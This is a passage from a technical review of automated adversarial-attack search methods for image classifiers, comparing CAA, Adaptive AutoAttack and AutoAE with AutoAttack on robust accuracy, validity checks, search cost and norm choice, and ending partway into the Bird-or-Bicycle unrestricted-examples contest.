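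Showing that an agent can invent an attack is harder than showing that it can break a defence. Some defences in AutoAdvExBench already have published attacks, which a language model may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues tested for this by giving the agent the earlier attack paper, and the agent's success rate did not improve significantly. This suggests that memory contributed little at the time, but a more capable agent could make better use of the same paper. A stronger test would use defences published after the language model's training ended that nobody has yet broken. If the agent broke one, an expert could simplify the attack, as with the formulas above, and check whether any step was missing from the literature.

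## Judging whether the searched attack is stronger

A search produces an attack policy that is usually claimed to be stronger than AutoAttack. Inside a norm ball, the evidence for such a claim is unusually easy to check. Anyone with the original image, the altered image and the model can confirm that no pixel value changed by more than the budget allows, that every value is still valid, and that the model now gives a wrong label, without knowing how the attack found the altered image.

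### What a success inside the ball proves

An attack policy can be chosen on the test images and still give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for those images. If someone tries 100 policies and reports the best one, the images it broke are still broken. Pooling the successes of all 100 policies would give an even tighter bound. Machine-learning researchers normally avoid tuning on test data because, when someone trains 100 classifiers and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck and will disappear on new images.

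Tuning on test images can still make the search method look better than it is. The tuned attack can show that a model gets at most 49% of these images right under attack, but the claim that a policy beats AutoAttack in general has to be tested on images and models not used in the search. Mao and colleagues therefore search on training images and report results on test images. Yao and colleagues' algorithm takes its search images from the same dataset that the finished attack is then run on, which is fine for measuring one model.

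The measured advantage of HO-FMN, a tuned minimum-norm attack, depends on the comparison chosen. Mura and colleagues ranked its configurations on one set of images, ran the top three on 1,000 others, and compared them with two versions of Auto-PGD. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the best of the three beat the better Auto-PGD version seven times. The configuration that ranked first in tuning, which a user would pick in advance, won four times, tied once, and lost four times. All the successes are valid, but the seven wins combine the results of three attacks.

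A misclassified image is normally enough to prove that an attack succeeded, except when the defence is randomised. Suppose a model rotates each image by a random angle and misclassifies a certain picture one time in twenty, whether or not anyone has altered it. An attack that tries 20 harmless variations and keeps the first one the model gets wrong has a 64% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.95^20). Because that error was due to chance, the model will probably classify the saved image correctly if it is run again.

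Evaluating the saved image again with fresh random draws corrects this. Yao and colleagues use ten fresh draws for each altered image and report the average, so the image in this example would count as about a twentieth of an error. A result from a single draw, especially the draw that the attack used to decide when to stop, is not a valid upper bound.

### Adversarially trained models

On models whose only defence is adversarial training, searched attacks barely improve on AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues searched for a CAA policy on one CIFAR-10 model and ran it unchanged on six others. They also ran a dedicated search for each model. These are the robust accuracies in the L-infinity ball with a budget of 8/255:

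| Defence | AutoAttack | Policy from the first model | Dedicated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (the first model) | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| With a penalty for unstable predictions (TRADES) | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
| With pre-training | 54.92% | 54.82% | 54.69% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |
| Training for a wide margin (MMA) | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
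| Classifier and generative model in one (JEM) | 8.15% | 7.47% | 7.28% |
| Restricted hidden features (PCL) | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the first model, the gain was seven images out of 10,000. The transferred policy achieved, on average, about three quarters of the improvement of dedicated searches. It also beat AutoAttack on models trained on other datasets, by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100, 0.29 on handwritten digits and 0.45 on house numbers. Someone testing another adversarially trained model would therefore gain little from a new search. Mao and colleagues warn that policies may not transfer to other kinds of defence.

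A net gain doesn't show how many images each attack breaks that the other misses. If CAA breaks 20 images that AutoAttack doesn't and misses 13 that AutoAttack breaks, the net gain is seven, but running both attacks would break 20 more images than AutoAttack alone. Mao and colleagues report only the totals, as most papers do.

Adaptive AutoAttack, the tool of Yao and colleagues, changed the results on five leading RobustBench models by between −0.08 and +0.02 points. Other searches covered four of these models. The next table combines the results with those that Liu and colleagues give for CAA and for AutoAE, their greedily built ensemble:

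| Model | AutoAttack | CAA | AutoAE | Adaptive AutoAttack, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.80% | 62.77% | 62.79% | 62.80%, 62.83%, 62.79% |
| 2 | 60.04% | 60.04% | 60.00% | 60.43%, 60.04%, 60.01% |
| 3 | 59.64% | not run | 59.18% | 59.22%, 59.32%, 59.56% |
| 4 | 59.53% | 59.38% | 59.38% | 59.54%, 59.54%, 59.51% |
| 5 | 57.14% | not run | not run | 57.11%, 57.24%, 57.16% |

Yao and colleagues use the third run for their main results. That run beats AutoAttack on four of the five models, but the average of the three runs beats it only on model 3. The third run doesn't look deliberately selected, because it was the weakest of the three on model 3. But on models 1, 2 and 4 the reported improvement comes from one run out of three. On model 2, the strongest and weakest runs differ by 42 images, six times CAA's gain in the previous table.

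On Model 3, all three runs of Adaptive AutoAttack beat AutoAttack, and so did AutoAE, which Liu and colleagues had built on a different model. Two independent search methods therefore show that AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness by about 0.4 points. On the other models, the strongest result from any search is within 0.15 points of AutoAttack's, though all the searches rely heavily on variants of PGD and could be failing to find adversarial examples for the same images.

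#### ImageNet

Gains are larger on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, dedicated CAA policies lowered robust accuracy from 40.03% to 38.21% on an adversarially trained model and from 21.54% to 19.27% on one that also filters noise from its internal features. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's additional classes and larger images leave more room for a better strategy.

The exact size of the gain is doubtful. Mao and colleagues say that they evaluated on 1,000 ImageNet images, but 38.21% can't be a result on 1,000 images, because any such result is a multiple of 0.1%. If AutoAttack's figure came from a different set of images, chance would matter a great deal. At this level of accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a result on 1,000 images and about 2.2 points for the difference between two separate samples of that size, which is more than the gain on the first model.

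Liu and colleagues tested every attack on the same 5,000 images. Across five ImageNet models, AutoAE lowered robust accuracy by 0.18 to 1.44 points more than AutoAttack did, with an average of 0.58. Its average improvement on 20 CIFAR-10 models was 0.08 points. There also seems to be more to gain on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 here, though perhaps less than the two points that CAA's results suggest.

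### Detectors, randomised defences and masked gradients

Yao and colleagues report that Adaptive AutoAttack found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more errors than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. None of the ten relies on adversarial training alone. Some of the largest gains were:

| What the defence does | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects suspicious inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% |
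| Transforms the input at random | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Compresses the image and distorts the logits | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer (k-Winners-Take-All) | 19.82% | 11.11% |

Yao and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack for this comparison by using its version for randomised models where a defence was random, and by adding differentiable stand-ins where a step had no derivative. Without the stand-ins, all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks would have failed on those defences, and the searched attack's gains would have looked even larger.

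The search does not always gain much over AutoAttack on unusual defences. On several others, the two were within half a percentage point of each other. On one of these, adversarial training that scatters the model's internal features, the search was slightly weaker, leaving 37.11% robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's 36.74%.

#### Two defences added to known models

Yao and colleagues took two models they had already tested and added defences to them. This gives a useful check on the search, because the robust accuracy of each model without the addition is known:

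| Model and attack | No addition | JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, AutoAttack | 60.04% | 60.72% | 49.53% |
| Strong model, searched | 60.01% | 60.04% | 41.99% |
| Weak model, AutoAttack | 5.15% | 15.27% | 22.29% |
| Weak model, searched | 5.16% | 5.24% | 13.45% |

JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid are a clear case of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, they seem to raise the weak model's robust accuracy from 5% to 15%. Once the search removed the reverse sigmoid and used a stand-in for compression, robust accuracy fell to within 0.1 points of its original value.

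The rotation results are harder to interpret. Rotation is meant as a defence, but it lowers the strong model's robust accuracy from 60% to 42%. The model probably misclassifies some rotated images even without an attack, and those mistakes count as errors. AutoAttack's figure includes them too, so the search's 7.5-point lead is still evidence of a stronger attack. On the weak model, measured robust accuracy is 8 points higher with rotation than without it. Either rotation helps there, or the search missed the remaining errors.

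#### The detector that fell furthest

The largest drop came on a model that rejects inputs when its confidence is too low. A successful attack has to make the model both wrong and confident. An image just across the decision boundary usually fails because the model's confidence is low there.

Yao and colleagues also change the scoring by excluding any test image for which the detector rejects both the original and the altered version. They divide the number of mistakes the detector accepts by the number of images that remain. If the detector rejects both versions of 10 images out of 100 and accepts a mistake on 54 others, the error rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%, and robust accuracy is 40%.

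AutoAttack left robust accuracy at 77.64%. The search found a sequence of three attacks that reduced it to 39.54%, and a longer search found eight attacks that reduced it to 26.87%. The three-attack sequence runs Square Attack with two versions of the DLR loss, then Auto-PGD with the margin loss on probabilities. Maximizing the margin loss pushes the probability of one wrong class towards one, which makes the model confidently wrong, as an attack must do to get past the detector. Yao and colleagues note that the defence's designers had used a similar objective in their own attack.

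### Better search or more computation

Some of these gains come from extra computation. The figure of 10 defences includes two results that used special settings. The detector result used eight attacks instead of three, and the search on the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model required a limit of 30 seconds per image. On that k-Winners-Take-All model, AutoAttack left 64.91% robust accuracy in 157 minutes, while the searched attack took 2,280 minutes.

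With the standard settings for every model, the gain on that network shrinks to 1.35 points. The summary then becomes gains of 3.1 to 38.1 points on 9 of the 24 defences. Five of these nine attacks ran faster than AutoAttack, and a sixth, the three-attack sequence against the detector, took about as long. For these six, at least, longer running time doesn't explain the improvement, although the search beforehand also takes compute.

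A fair test would also give AutoAttack the extra time. More random starts help it considerably on some networks, as Croce and colleagues found with Square Attack on a k-Winners-Take-All model. If AutoAttack with ten times the computation matched the searched attack, the search would have found an attack that needs less computation rather than one that finds errors AutoAttack cannot find.

### Comparison with attacks written by hand

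A large gain over AutoAttack doesn't mean that the search has found everything. These are three cases in which people had already written an attack for the defence:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Searched attack | Attack written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on confidence | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks | 36.9%, or 31.6% with black-box attacks added |
| Detector that tests how an input responds to noise and to further attack | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
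| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |

Each handmade attack used a component that the search space lacked. The search beat the handmade attack only on the first detector, using eight attacks instead of three. For these defences, the searched attack is a much better first test than AutoAttack, but it is not a good reason to skip the handmade attack.

The gaps between 3.07% and 0% and between 2.31% and 0.16% matter little in practice, because the defence has failed at either figure. The gap matters more on the first detector, where someone who had only the three-attack result would have thought the model about 13 points more robust than it is now known to be.

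### Changing the norm

All 24 tests of Adaptive AutoAttack and all tests of HO-FMN use the L-infinity ball. Evidence for other norms comes mainly from CAA, AutoAE and the memetic algorithm of Sun and colleagues.

CAA needs a new search with a different pool of attacks for L2. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 69.26% under AutoAttack, 69.22% under a transferred CAA policy and 69.20% under a dedicated one. CAA's gain of 0.04 to 0.06 points is about the same as in the L-infinity ball. On ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3, the dedicated policy gained about 1.2 points on one model but only 0.2 on another.

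AutoAE beat AutoAttack less often in L2 than in L-infinity. Its ensemble left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity ball. In the L2 ball, the two attacks left exactly the same robust accuracy on 11 of 15 models. AutoAE lowered it by 0.1 points or less on three of the other four, and a drop of about 3.3 points on the remaining model accounts for nearly the whole L2 gain. Such a large, isolated drop could mean that AutoAttack missed a weakness specific to that model, but it is also worth checking independently.

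#### Why steps differ

An attack has to be rebuilt for each norm because the best direction depends on the shape of the ball. Mura and colleagues state the rule in a general form: among all changes of size one, take the one that raises the loss most, treating the loss as linear. Suppose an input has three values and the loss has slopes of 3, 1 and 0.5 with respect to them:

| Norm | Best change of size one | Rise in loss |
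|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, 1, 1) | 4.5 |
| L2 | (0.94, 0.31, 0.16) | 3.2 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 |

In L-infinity, each value has its own limit, so every value moves as far as it can. In L2, all values share one limit, and the attack moves the values with the steepest slopes the most. In L1, it moves only the single steepest value. Using the L-infinity direction in the L2 ball would let each value move by only 0.58, and the loss would rise by 2.6 instead of 3.2. With thousands of values and a few steep slopes, this mismatch can weaken the attack much more.

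The same reasoning explains why a loss function that works well in one norm may work less well in another. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so two losses with slopes of (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) produce steps in different directions, even though they differ only in the sign of the weak slope. Their L2 steps are nearly the same. By contrast, slopes of (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3) produce the same L-infinity step but almost perpendicular L2 steps. Getting many weak slopes right is therefore more useful in L-infinity than in L2, where the strong slopes matter most.

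#### Why projections and random starts differ

Projection differs as well. L1 projection subtracts the same amount from every change, stopping at zero. If the changes are 5, 3 and 1 and the budget is 6, it subtracts 1 from each and leaves 4, 2 and 0. L0 projection with a limit of two values keeps the two largest changes, 5 and 3. Both projections therefore repeatedly discard small changes, which an L-infinity attack would build up over many steps.

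A random start is useful in L-infinity attacks but can ruin an L0 attack. Adding noise to every value, however small the noise, uses up the L0 budget immediately. Sheatsley and colleagues found this in their tests on handwritten digits, where the L0 attacks with a random start were among the few that did badly.

Searches also choose different attacks for different norms. For L-infinity, AutoAE uses the multi-targeted attack for 378 of its 633 steps. For L2, it uses DDN for 625 of 752 steps. DDN shrinks the perturbation whenever the image fools the model and otherwise steps towards a larger loss. CAA's L2 policy also uses DDN for the last 1,000 of its 1,225 steps. Neither tool includes DDN among its candidate attacks for L-infinity.

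Mao and colleagues leave out L1 because they consider L1 attacks uncommon in practice. Neither AutoAE nor the study by Sheatsley and colleagues covers L1, so the gains reported for L-infinity and L2 do not show how well a searched attack would perform in the L1 ball.

### How the ranking of attacks changes

Sheatsley and colleagues give the broadest evidence on whether good attacks carry over. They ran their 576 attacks on seven datasets under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Three datasets contain images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10), two contain network traffic, and the other two contain phishing websites and malware.

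They score each attack over a range of budgets. They plot the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget, and call the resulting curve the Pareto Ensemble Attack. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and this one, so a smaller area is better. An attack that is excellent at one budget but poor at the rest gets a bad score. No single attack achieved the lowest accuracy at every budget.

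They then compare rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Attack rankings agreed fairly well within a norm but poorly between norms, with the greatest disagreement between L0 and L-infinity. Under L0, rankings were similar across almost all datasets. Under L-infinity, the attacks that did best on digits also did best on clothing, and rankings on the two network-traffic datasets agreed almost perfectly, but rankings agreed less between images and traffic. Under L2, rankings also changed a great deal between ordinary and adversarially trained models.

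CIFAR-10 matched no other dataset in any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of its images, which have 3,072 values each, while the next largest inputs have 784. Mao, Yao, Liu, Sun and their colleagues built or tested most of their searched attacks on CIFAR-10, and a policy that is best there may be a poor choice for a malware detector or a network monitor.

CAA's policy did transfer from CIFAR-10 to digits and house numbers, but that result is compatible with the rank correlations. Mao and colleagues moved one strong policy between adversarially trained models in one norm, whereas the rank correlations also depend on hundreds of mediocre attacks that nobody would choose. A policy can remain slightly better than AutoAttack while the order of the attacks below it changes completely.

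Sheatsley and colleagues also measured how far the best of their attacks improved on known ones. On handwritten digits, they recorded the smallest change that brought a model's accuracy below 1%, as a share of the largest possible change:

| Norm | Best known attack | Best of the 576 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 41% |
| L2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% |
| L-infinity | 0.24 | 0.22 | 8% |

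This suggests that L0 and L2 leave more room for new combinations than L-infinity, which researchers have focused on. The L2 figure probably exaggerates the difference. DeepFool and FAB, two known L2 attacks, lowered accuracy very quickly but only to just above 1%, so they counted as failures and the comparison used the slower Carlini–Wagner attack instead.

### How far the results still apply

The CAA, Adaptive AutoAttack and AutoAE results date from 2020 to 2023, and the leaderboard has changed since. Liu and colleagues used standings from January 2022, when the strongest CIFAR-10 model on the L-infinity leaderboard had 66.53% robust accuracy under AutoAE. By July 2024, Mura and colleagues were testing a RobustBench model that classified 71.7% of 1,000 images correctly under their best attack. That figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points and comes from a single tuned attack, so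 it is not a leaderboard score, but it shows how much models had improved in two and a half years.

AutoAttack was still the standard test in 2026, so a search run today would be compared with the same baseline on stronger models. Its gains would probably be small, as they were on older adversarially trained models, but newer training methods could leave weaknesses that the older models did not have.

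### Checks for a claimed gain

Someone who reads that a searched attack beats AutoAttack can ask for the following:

1. **The altered images.** Measure their distance from the originals with separate code, check the pixel range, and run them through the complete original model, including any defence that the attack removed to compute gradients.
2. **The same test for both attacks.** Small differences in the budget matter when gains are tiny. One of the five leading models above has a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.
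3. **The number of images.** A gain of 0.07 points is seven images out of 10,000, and on a test of 1,000 images it is not even one.
4. **Every run.** Ask how many times the authors ran the search and whether they report the average, the best run or all of them pooled. Pooled runs give a valid bound but need the computation of all the runs.
5. **Fresh draws for a random model, and acceptance by the detector if there is one.** An error that occurred once during the attack is not enough.
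6. **A baseline with equal resources.** Give AutoAttack the same time, more random starts and the same stand-ins for steps without a derivative.
7. **The images that only the new attack broke.** This number shows what it adds to an existing test, even if its total is no better.
8. **The best handmade attack.** If someone has already broken the defence, AutoAttack is too easy an opponent.
9. **Another norm and another dataset**, if the claim is about attacks in general.

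Anyone with the top CIFAR-10 model could settle the doubt about AutoAE's figure of 46.3% on it if they had the altered images to check. If that figure refers to the full test set of 10,000 images, the ensemble built for that model broke about 2,000 more images than the general one. But the figure has only one decimal place, which might mean that the test used fewer images. At one byte per value, all 10,000 altered images would fit in a file of about 31 megabytes.

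## Counting the cost of the search

Papers on attack search often claim that the attacks they find are stronger and faster than AutoAttack. The speed figures cover only the finished attack, so anyone who has to run the search first must add the search time, which is usually longer than the attack itself takes.

### CAA's sixfold speed-up

In their abstract, Mao and colleagues claim that CAA is six times faster than AutoAttack. The figure is the ratio of AutoAttack's 4,850 gradient evaluations per image to the 800 used by CAA's best L-infinity policy. They don't time either attack. The 800 appears to be the sum of 450 and 225 for the policy's two MT stages, which attack nine targets each, and 125 for CW.

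The published code uses more gradient evaluations than this. In *test_attacker.py*, the script that runs the policy, the second and third attacks each run twice, once from the original image and once from the previous attack's output. With nine targets, this takes 450 + 2 × 225 + 2 × 125 = 1,150 gradient evaluations. If Mao and colleagues used this script for their results, the policy needs 44% more computation than they report. The script runs only finished policies, so we can't tell from it whether the search counted 200 steps, as in the printed objective, or 800.

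Mao and colleagues' figure of 4,850 for AutoAttack is also doubtful, and they do not explain how they arrived at it. In the standard version, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps, and targeted Auto-PGD and targeted FAB each take 100 steps for each of nine classes. These attacks use at most 1,900 gradient evaluations per image in total, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 queries.

The average is lower still, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has broken it. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted AutoAttack's forward passes, which compute the model's output, and its backward passes, which compute the gradient. A gradient evaluation needs one of each, while a query needs only a forward pass. One of their models appears to be the ResNet-50 on which Mao and colleagues searched. These are the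 averages per test image, allowing for the 13% of images that the model gets wrong without an attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, measured | 3,910 | 980 |
| CAA's policy, from the reported 800 | about 700 | about 700 |
| CAA's policy, from the published script | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

AutoAttack therefore computes about as many gradients as CAA's published script. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, CAA's policy is two to three times faster on this network. Most of that saving comes from leaving out Square Attack, which is AutoAttack's safeguard against gradient masking and accounts for about 2,460 of AutoAttack's 3,910 forward passes.

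The sixfold figure also applies only to the L-infinity ball. CAA's L2 policy takes 9 × 100 + 125 + 1,000 = 2,025 gradient evaluations, so 4,850 would be 2.4 times as many. In the code's README, *This is the Pytorch implementation of the AAAI2021 paper Composite Adversarial Attacks*, the developers warn that they did not fully test the L2 attack because it takes so long to run.

None of these figures includes the search, which took three GPU-days and attacked about 168 times as many images as the final test. A search that yields a faster attack pays for itself after enough runs:

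```
runs to break even = search time / (AutoAttack's time - searched attack's time)
```

Suppose AutoAttack takes ten hours on a model. If CAA's policy really were six times faster, each run would save 8.3 hours, and the total time saved would exceed the 72 hours of searching on the ninth run. If the policy were only twice as fast, that would take 15 runs.

### Adaptive AutoAttack's twofold speed-up

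Yao and colleagues report search times alongside attack times, which makes their claim much easier to check. They describe their attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the 14 defences where the two had similar strength. The median speed-up on those defences is about 1.8, and individual results range from slightly slower to 3.6 times faster. This comparison also leaves out the search. Here are some of their results in minutes, all on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, with the totals and break-even points added:

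| Defence | AutoAttack | Searched attack | Search | Search and attack | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading RobustBench model | 818 | 226 | 761 | 987 | 2 |
| Strong model with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 621 | 210 | 585 | 795 | 2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 49 | 22 | 189 | 211 | 7 |
| Standard adversarial training | 25 | 20 | 88 | 108 | 18 |
| Random input transformations | 19 | 17 | 99 | 116 | 50 |
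| Defensive distillation | 4 | 4 | 84 | 88 | never |
| Weak model with random rotation | 114 | 374 | 1,023 | 1,397 | never |

Searching for an attack and then running it took longer than running AutoAttack in all 26 experiments. With standard settings, the total for the 24 defences was about 256 hours, compared with 109 for AutoAttack. In eight experiments, the attack found by the search was no faster than AutoAttack, so no number of runs would make up for the time spent searching.

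Speed matters less when the searched attack is much stronger. On the weak model with random rotation, the search lowered robust accuracy by almost nine points, which may justify 23 hours of searching for someone who needs an accurate figure. On the leading RobustBench model, the searched attack was only 0.01 points stronger, so the main reason to use it is the time it saves.

Much of that saving probably comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which AutoAttack runs on every image that its first two attacks fail to break. None of the attacks that Yao and colleagues found for the five RobustBench models includes either one. A user who already has good reason to think that a model doesn't mask gradients could drop Square Attack by hand and save a good deal of time without any search.

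### The bound on search time

Yao and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on the search: it takes at most 4/3 of the time permitted for the attack. Let T be the time limit per image for each attack in the sequence. Running three attacks on 10,000 images can then take up to

```
3 × 10,000 × T = 30,000 T
```

To choose one attack, the search spends at most 6,400 T on its first round of successive halving (64 candidates on 100 images each) and half as long on each later round as on the one before. However many rounds there are, the total stays below twice the first round:

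```
6,400 T + 3,200 T + 1,600 T + ...  <  12,800 T
```

Three attacks therefore need less than 38,400 T, or 1.28 times the permitted attack time, which Yao and colleagues round up to 4/3. The ratio is 1.12 with the three rounds that 64 candidates actually require. The derivation leaves out the initial search for stand-ins and removable layers, which Yao and colleagues consider negligible.

This bound is easy to misread because it applies to the time allowed, and attacks rarely use all of it. For the leading RobustBench model, the limit was three seconds per image and attack, which allowed 1,500 minutes for the attack and up to 2,000 minutes for the search. The attack finished in 226 minutes and the search in 761, so the search took 3.4 times as long. In 25 of the 26 experiments, the search took at least 1.6 times as long as the attack.

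Yao and colleagues also contradict themselves about running time. When they discuss adversarially trained models, they attribute the speed-ups to their tool also optimising for runtime. Under limitations, they write that the search does not model runtime and may choose a slow attack even when a fast one exists. The second statement matches the algorithm, since its score contains no term for time and its time limit only rejects attacks that exceed it. If two attacks within the limit break the same images, the search can pick the slower one because of a small difference in cross-entropy. Breaking such ties by running time would be a simple improvement.

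A smaller search might make the method competitive on its first run. Halving the initial sample roughly halves the search time, and on the eight models where Yao and colleagues tried this, robust accuracy rose by at most about 0.4 points. If the search time also halved on the leading RobustBench model, search and attack would take about 607 minutes, less than AutoAttack's 818. On the same assumption, the method would also be faster than AutoAttack on four other defences. But the eight test models were all small, and AutoAttack needs less than an hour on each. A rise in robust accuracy of even 0.1 points would also exceed the search's usual advantage on adversarially trained models.

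### When a policy can be reused

The break-even counts assume that someone runs the same attack several times. Few people need to attack one model with the same test images twice, so reuse usually means running the policy on a different model, as a developer might when testing every version of a model during training. The saving is worth having only if the policy stays strong on the new model.

CAA provides good evidence for reuse among adversarially trained models. Mao and colleagues took the policy they had found on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and ran it on three other network designs and three other datasets. They also ran a new search for each. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was under each policy than under AutoAttack:

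| New task | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Reduction, reused policy | Reduction, dedicated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DenseNet | 50.27% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Inception | 48.12% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| House numbers | 56.36% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | 88.61% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The dedicated searches improved on the reused policy by 0 to 0.17 points. On DenseNet, the search returned the same policy it had found for ResNet-50, and Mao and colleagues conclude that a new search was unnecessary there. The other policies were also similar, and five of the six begin with MT twice and end with a different gradient attack. If each search took three GPU-days, as the first one did, the six together would have taken 18 GPU-days.

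Mao and colleagues do not guarantee transfer to other kinds of defence, but they recommend putting stronger and more varied attacks in the pool to make it more likely. Some of what Adaptive AutoAttack finds cannot transfer, such as an instruction to remove the reverse sigmoid, which is useless on a model without one. A new search makes most sense for an unfamiliar defence, which is also where it is hardest to spread the computation over many models.

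Even then, the search need not start from scratch. Yao and colleagues suggest letting their tool learn from earlier models, and they already reduce the search space by turning off averaging over random draws for models without randomness. A user could also test a few published policies on a small sample before deciding whether to search. If one matched the best known attack, a search might not be worthwhile.

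Someone who downloads a published policy only has to run it, just as users of AutoAttack don't have to repeat its development, so the attack time alone is the right figure to compare. AutoAE, the method of Liu, Peng and Tang, spreads its search compute especially widely, since one ensemble ran unchanged on 45 models.

### Spending less on hopeless images

AutoAttack uses most of its computation on images for which it never finds an adversarial example. On the ResNet-50 above, about 49% of the test images survive, and each goes through all 1,900 gradient evaluations. These images account for about 95% of the gradients that AutoAttack computes. An attack that stops earlier on such images can avoid much of this computation without searching for a policy.

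The measured accuracy remains an upper bound, because the evaluation counts an abandoned image as robust. It is hard to tell which images to abandon.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues use the margin loss for this. They first attacked five models for 2,000 iterations to find out which images could be broken, then attacked them again and tracked the losses. The breakable images tended to have higher losses than the others, and the difference grew as the attack went on. Their method is called Adaptive Auto Attack, nearly the same name as the search tool of Yao and colleagues, but it runs one fixed procedure on every model:

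1. Attack every image for 25 iterations from a random start.
2. Sort the images that are still unbroken by loss and set aside those with the lowest losses.
3. Restart the attack on the rest with five more iterations than before, up to 50.
4. Repeat, setting aside 10% more each time until the share reaches 90%, and then raise it slowly to 97%.

The method also learns where to start. Before each attack, it moves the image in a direction that raises some of the model's logits and lowers others. These directions are random in the first round. After that, the method favours raising or lowering each class's logit depending on which led to successful attacks. For instance, if successful attacks on a model usually began by lowering the correct class's logit, later attacks will usually begin that way too.

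On all 47 models, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this attack left slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average. It used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The claimed tenfold speed-up therefore refers to forward passes, and the saving in running time is probably somewhat smaller. Since the attack needs no search, it saves computation from the first run.

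Better starting points seem to strengthen the attack more than discarding images does. With 500 iterations per image, ordinary PGD left 52.98% robust accuracy on a model trained with feature scattering. Using the learned directions to choose starting points reduced this to 38.08%, and discarding images as well reduced it to 36.72%, close to AutoAttack's 36.62%.

The savings are smaller on models that are difficult for gradient attacks. On the feature-scattering model and two others, the method saved only about a third of AutoAttack's backward passes. On these three models, ordinary PGD with 100 iterations overestimates robust accuracy by 18 to 30 points compared with AutoAttack, so a test that uses little compute is also most likely to mislead there. The method has no gradient-free component, so it is still worth running Square Attack on an unfamiliar defence, at least on a sample of the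 surviving images.

Attacking fewer wrong classes also saves compute. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities because attacking all of them would take too long. Nine covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has 99 and ImageNet has 999, so targeting them all would take 11 and 111 times as much compute as targeting nine. A better rule for choosing targets could find more errors with the same compute, or the same errors with fewer targets.

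Both ideas could also reduce the computation a search needs. For example, CAA could stop attacking images whose losses are very low while it compares policies. It would have to apply the same rule to every policy. Otherwise, a policy might score well only because it had more time on the difficult images.

### A short form for reporting cost

Four entries are enough for a reader to work out whether a searched attack saves anything. This is how they look for Adaptive AutoAttack on the leading RobustBench model:

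| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Total time, number of candidates and images per candidate, including failed or repeated searches | 761 minutes for one search; 192 candidates on 100 to 400 images each |
| Attack | Time for the whole test set, with forward and backward passes if possible, and the same figures for AutoAttack | 226 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, on 10,000 images |
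| Hardware | Type and number of processors, the same for both attacks | One RTX 2080 Ti |
| Reuse | Runs to break even, and the other models on which the unchanged policy has worked | Two runs; no results on other models |

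## What is lost when the norm ball is removed

All the gains and running times so far come from attacks that stay inside a norm ball. Mao and colleagues also ran CAA without one, against two defences that single attacks had barely affected, and reported robust accuracies of 7.9% and 4.0%. This search gained more than 90 points, compared with the few tenths of a point that searches inside the ball usually gain on adversarially trained models. The result is much harder to interpret, because without a ball there is no automatic way to check that the original labels are still correct for the altered images.

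### The Bird-or-Bicycle experiment

The images and both defences come from a contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). A model in this contest labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It may abstain on any number of the attackers' images, but on at most 20% of a set of clean images, so it can't win by refusing every picture. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture. They win if the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

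An attacker's picture need not resemble any test image, so people have to decide what it shows. At least three judges look at each picture, and it counts only if all of them are certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, this procedure makes it possible to accept arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images.

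The organisers first held a warm-up with fixed attacks and no human judges. The leaderboard in Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the contest's code page, gives the accuracy of each model under each attack. The last column adds the CAA results:

| Model | Corruptions | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary attack | CAA sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.9% |
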